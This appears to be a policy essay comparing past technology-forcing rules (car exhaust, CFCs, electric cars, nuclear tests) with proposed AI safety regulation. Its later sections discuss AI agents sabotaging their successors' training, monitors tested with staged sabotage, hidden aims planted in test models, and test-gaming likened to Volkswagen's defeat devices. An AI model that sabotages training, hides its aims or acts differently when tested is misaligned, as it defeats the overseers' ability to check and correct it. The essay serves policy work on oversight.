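The company with a one-in-ten chance of success will now try if the penalty is about 10% likely. The regulator then has to tell honest effort from a show of effort, which is hard when the company knows more about the technology than the regulator does.

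### Catalytic converters

The Clean Air Act of 1970 required 1975 cars to emit 90% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons than 1970 cars. Nitrogen oxide emissions had to fall 90% from 1971 levels by the 1976 model year, according to MECA's *Regulatory Background on the U.S. Mobile Source Emission Control Program*. The Cry Wolf Project's *Clean Air Act of 1970* quotes Lee Iacocca, then a Ford executive, warning that the bill "could prevent continued production of automobiles".

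The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could suspend the 1975 standards once, for one year. The U.S. Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency* (1973) sets out the conditions. A carmaker had to show that effective technology wasn't available and that it had made all good-faith efforts. The suspension also had to be essential to the public interest or public health, and a National Academy of Sciences study must not have indicated that the technology was available.

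William Ruckelshaus, who ran the EPA, turned down five companies' requests for a delay in May 1972. An appeals court sent four of the cases back to him because it thought wrongly refusing a delay was riskier than wrongly granting one. In April 1973 he granted the delay but set two interim standards.

| Standard, in grams per mile | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide |
|---|---|---|
| Cars without controls | 8.7 | 87 |
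| National, 1974 | 3.0 | 28 |
| National interim, 1975 | 1.5 | 15 |
| California interim, 1975 | 0.9 | 9 |
| The Act's original 1975 limit | 0.41 | 3.4 |

The California standard was strict enough to require catalytic converters on about a tenth of the country's new cars. Ruckelshaus wanted every manufacturer to learn to mass-produce converters before the whole industry needed them. He thought most models elsewhere could meet the national standard without catalysts, but the share of new cars with an oxidising catalyst rose from zero in 1974 to 81% in 1975, according to the National Research Council. One likely reason is that earlier controls had made cars drive worse and use more fuel, so catalysts brought some direct benefit.

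The full target took longer to meet. Congress and the EPA put off the final standards several times, and the three-way catalyst, which also removes nitrogen oxides, became common only in 1981. Catalysts also depended on a second rule, about lead in petrol, because lead makes them less effective.

The EPA learned a great deal through the delay clause, because companies that wanted more time had to open their records. It heard from carmakers and catalyst suppliers and subpoenaed documents. The hearings took place in an information vacuum that, according to Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art*, the antitrust settlement had created by forbidding carmakers to share their research on emissions controls.

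The same industry held off a similar rule on airbags for nearly 20 years. Gerard and Lave (2007), in *Experiments in technology forcing*, compare the catalyst rule with the Department of Transportation's 1969 airbag mandate. They attribute the delay in making airbags compulsory to politics and the regulatory process, not to cost or complexity. Mashaw and Harfst describe how the federal car-safety agency lost so badly in court that by the mid-1980s it had mostly stopped making rules and turned to recalls. So a rule with a feasible target can still fail if the regulator can't defend it in court.

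### Substitutes for CFCs

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans, damage the ozone layer. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to halve CFC use by 1998, and in 1990 and 1992 they strengthened this to a complete ban. The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out and threatened to ban trade in goods made with CFCs, so it carried a real penalty without a world regulator.

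Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, tested whether the treaty led companies to develop substitutes. She counted patents that mentioned 14 candidate molecules and compared them with patents on similar industrial chemicals unrelated to ozone. By her main estimate, the treaty increased patents on the substitutes by 400%, and a second method gave 135%. CFC production and consumption fell by more than 80% within a decade.

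Others think the treaty succeeded because substitutes already existed. Dialogue Earth points out that DuPont, the largest producer, had identified the leading substitute in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980. Dugoua replies that chemists knew of these molecules but still had to study their toxicity and adapt equipment. If companies had been holding back finished inventions, patents would have jumped as soon as governments signed, but they rose gradually.

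Dugoua's evidence that the treaty increased research is good. But DuPont's head start probably mattered too, because it made the research likely to succeed. She also found that the American ban on CFCs in spray cans, which took effect in 1978, produced no such rise in patents. Companies could switch to pump sprays, so the ban didn't force them to invent anything.

### California's electric cars

In 1990 California ordered large carmakers to make 2% of their new cars zero-emission by 1998, 5% by 2001 and 10% by 2003. The batteries weren't ready. In December 1995 a panel of four experts reported that better ones wouldn't reach the market until 2000 or 2001, and the state then dropped the 1998 and 2001 targets.

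The California Air Resources Board's *Final Statement of Reasons for Rulemaking* explains that the board feared poor early cars could set the whole programme back by far more than five years. In return, seven carmakers promised to test advanced batteries in customers' cars and to sell cleaner conventional cars nationwide.

The state kept weakening the rule. By 2001 it had let large carmakers meet eight of the ten required percentage points with cars that were very clean but not emission-free. A federal judge then stopped the state from enforcing even that version for 2003 and 2004 models, according to the California Air Resources Board's *Zero-emission Vehicle Regulation*.

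The mandate survived, however, and the state adopted a stricter one in 2022, though the federal government has since tried to block it. The US Department of Energy estimates that battery packs became about 90% cheaper between 2008 and 2023 (Davis Vanguard, *The Mandate Might Be Cancelled, but Net Zero Lives On*, 2026). That drop came long after the original deadlines and surely had many causes outside California. Miller and Solomon give the mandate some credit for bringing hybrid cars to market sooner. It seems to have encouraged research, but it couldn't ensure that the batteries would be ready by the deadlines.

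### Nuclear tests

Governments waited for detection tools before trying to ban all nuclear tests. The 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from a distance. It left out underground tests, because the United States and the Soviet Union couldn't agree on inspections and seismologists couldn't reliably tell a small explosion from an earthquake. Testing moved underground, and a comprehensive treaty opened for signature only in 1996, after decades of work on monitoring. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, partly over doubts about verification.

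No government faced a deadline for improving the monitoring or a penalty for missing one, and any government that wanted to keep testing could use flaws in the monitoring as an excuse. Verification was probably not the only obstacle, since weapons designers wanted more tests. Still, the partial treaty ended American, Soviet and British tests in the open air 33 years before the full treaty was ready, which is a good argument for banning what inspectors can already check.

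### What the successes had in common

| Case | Measurable target | Technical path | Who had to comply | Power to change the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car exhaust | Grams per mile in a set test | Working prototypes | A few large carmakers | One year, on strict conditions |
| CFCs | Amounts produced and used | Known molecules, little tested in use | A limited number of chemical producers | Governments could revise the treaty |
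| Electric cars | Share of cars with no exhaust | Batteries too weak and costly | Seven carmakers at first | Review every two years |
| Underground nuclear tests | Explosions, but small ones looked like earthquakes | Slowly improving seismology | A few governments | No regulator and no date |

The comparison between the exhaust and electric-car rules is the most useful, because both had measurable targets and applied to much the same companies. They differed most in the technology available. Carmakers already had catalysts that worked in prototypes, while an affordable long-range battery was years away.

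A rule is easier to enforce when it covers only a few companies, but those companies can also more easily agree that something can't be done. A regulator should therefore listen to suppliers and other outsiders, who have something to sell if it can be done.

California's mandate might not have survived without the power to move its date, but companies that expect a delay have less reason to hurry. The EPA's clause was better designed than most, because it allowed a delay of only one year and required companies to prove their case for it. Four cases are too few to show which condition matters most, and people remember the dramatic successes.

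### AI's first deadlines

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, has produced the earliest deadline. Officials and the companies agreed on 3 December that each company would form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. They would have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies could therefore hire auditors a month before there are standards for them to check.

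Missing this deadline carries no penalty. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* reports that the accord seems to have no legal force and that nothing released by then gave the new federal task force a role in enforcing it.

The target is also easy to meet, since hiring an auditor, like switching to pump sprays, takes little new invention. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people inside the company for four months to examine whether models could work against their developers without being noticed. That work is valuable, even if the access falls short of what Sam Altman had pledged.

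Illinois will require independent compliance audits every year from 2028, according to Tam in *United States*. That gives audit firms a guaranteed market and some time to hire. California's register of AI auditors could help developers find qualified ones, but it doesn't oblige anyone to build or buy anything. Together the two states may create an auditing profession, but they won't necessarily produce better tests, because a compliance audit doesn't need them.

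Keith reports that Matt Schruers, who heads a technology industry association, thinks lawmakers should first define what an AI audit measures and against which standards. A long discussion would benefit his members, but he is right that an auditor without a standard can do little except check paperwork. Lawmakers can avoid California's mistake of the 1960s by setting the audit date now, with an earlier deadline for a public body to write the standard. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked the Senate in September for mandatory independent audits and for standards set by the government, not by the companies.

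The proposal to reserve compute for published safety research, for which Lifland and colleagues gave 25% as an example, would make companies devote resources to the problem, but a company could comply and discover nothing. In 1970, the equivalent would have been ordering Ford to spend a quarter of its engineering budget on exhausts. The rule is still reasonable for problems where nobody can yet define success, since publication at least lets outsiders judge the work.

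### What companies do before a rule arrives

Rules can have effects before they apply. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies. They found that responsible-AI work had become more professional and routine, although staff still lacked training and support from their organisations. They urge policymakers to use the "signaling power of anticipated regulation", because companies build up staff and procedures when they expect a rule. California's regulator likewise credited its 1990 mandate with significant advances in batteries years before any carmaker had to comply.

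This supports announcing a demanding target early, even if it takes effect later. But two-thirds of the studies used interviews, and only two of the 161 ran controlled experiments, so the review can't show how much of the change came from expected regulation. Only nine studies included participants from Asia. The review also covers responsible AI in general, including fairness and privacy, and contains less about the few companies that build frontier models.

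Deng and colleagues also warn against regulation that rewards procedural compliance over real accountability. A company that expects an audit may hire people to prepare documents for the auditor without improving its monitoring. The risk is greatest when a rule requires a company to produce a document or appoint someone, as the accord does.

### A clean exhaust and a safe model

In 1970 people knew what a clean exhaust was. An engineer could run a car through a standard test and measure the grams of carbon monoxide it emitted per mile. Under later rules, regulators also tested cars after years of use and could order a recall if a model failed.

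No comparable instrument exists for a frontier model, as the comparison with carbon emissions showed. Krywko (2026), in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reports that the systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Volkswagen gamed even the exhaust test by programming diesel cars to recognise when they were being officially tested and run cleaner during the test.

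This is a strong argument against a general duty to build safe models by a set date. It is much weaker against rules for particular tools, because a regulator can often stage problems and count how many the tool finds.

Take monitors that watch AI agents for sabotage. Suppose a law requires a monitor to miss less than a share $m$ of staged attempts. If the monitor catches every attempt in a test, the number of attempts needed to show this with 95% confidence is

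$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-m)}.$$

That comes to 59 attempts for a 5% miss rate, 299 for 1% and about 3,000 for 0.1%. The first two are small numbers for companies that run a thousand agents in a single evaluation. Staged attempts may be easier to catch than real ones, so outsiders would have to design a new set for each test and keep it secret.

| Tool | What a regulator could measure | How well it meets the conditions |
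|---|---|---|
| Monitors for AI agents | Share of staged sabotage caught, and how quickly | Well, since there are few developers and they already use such monitors |
| DNA order screening | Share of disguised test orders refused | Well, if the law covers every supplier |
| Sorting compute by purpose | Share of planted jobs that company records classify correctly | Fairly well, but nobody has shown that it works at scale |
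| Chips that report their activity | Whether reports match computations that inspectors already know | Partly, since few firms design advanced chips but the research is at an early stage |
| Detection of hidden aims | Share of deliberately trained aims that auditors find | Poorly, since real hidden aims may look quite different |

A law on monitors could copy much of the 1970 design. It might require developers to catch 99% of staged sabotage by January 2028, and forbid those who fail from using agents to build new models. A developer that had made an honest effort could open its records to the regulator and apply once for an extra year, during which it would have to catch 95%.

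The extension would also have to require the developer to keep its agents away from the training of their successors during the extra year. The 1975 delay meant another year of somewhat dirtier cars, and air pollution clears when emissions fall, but an agent that sabotages its successor's training could do damage that nobody can undo.

Lawmakers can't yet write such a rule for hidden aims. They could require developers to find aims that outsiders have trained into test models, which would probably improve detection methods. But a perfect score would show only that developers can find the kinds of aims people already know how to plant.
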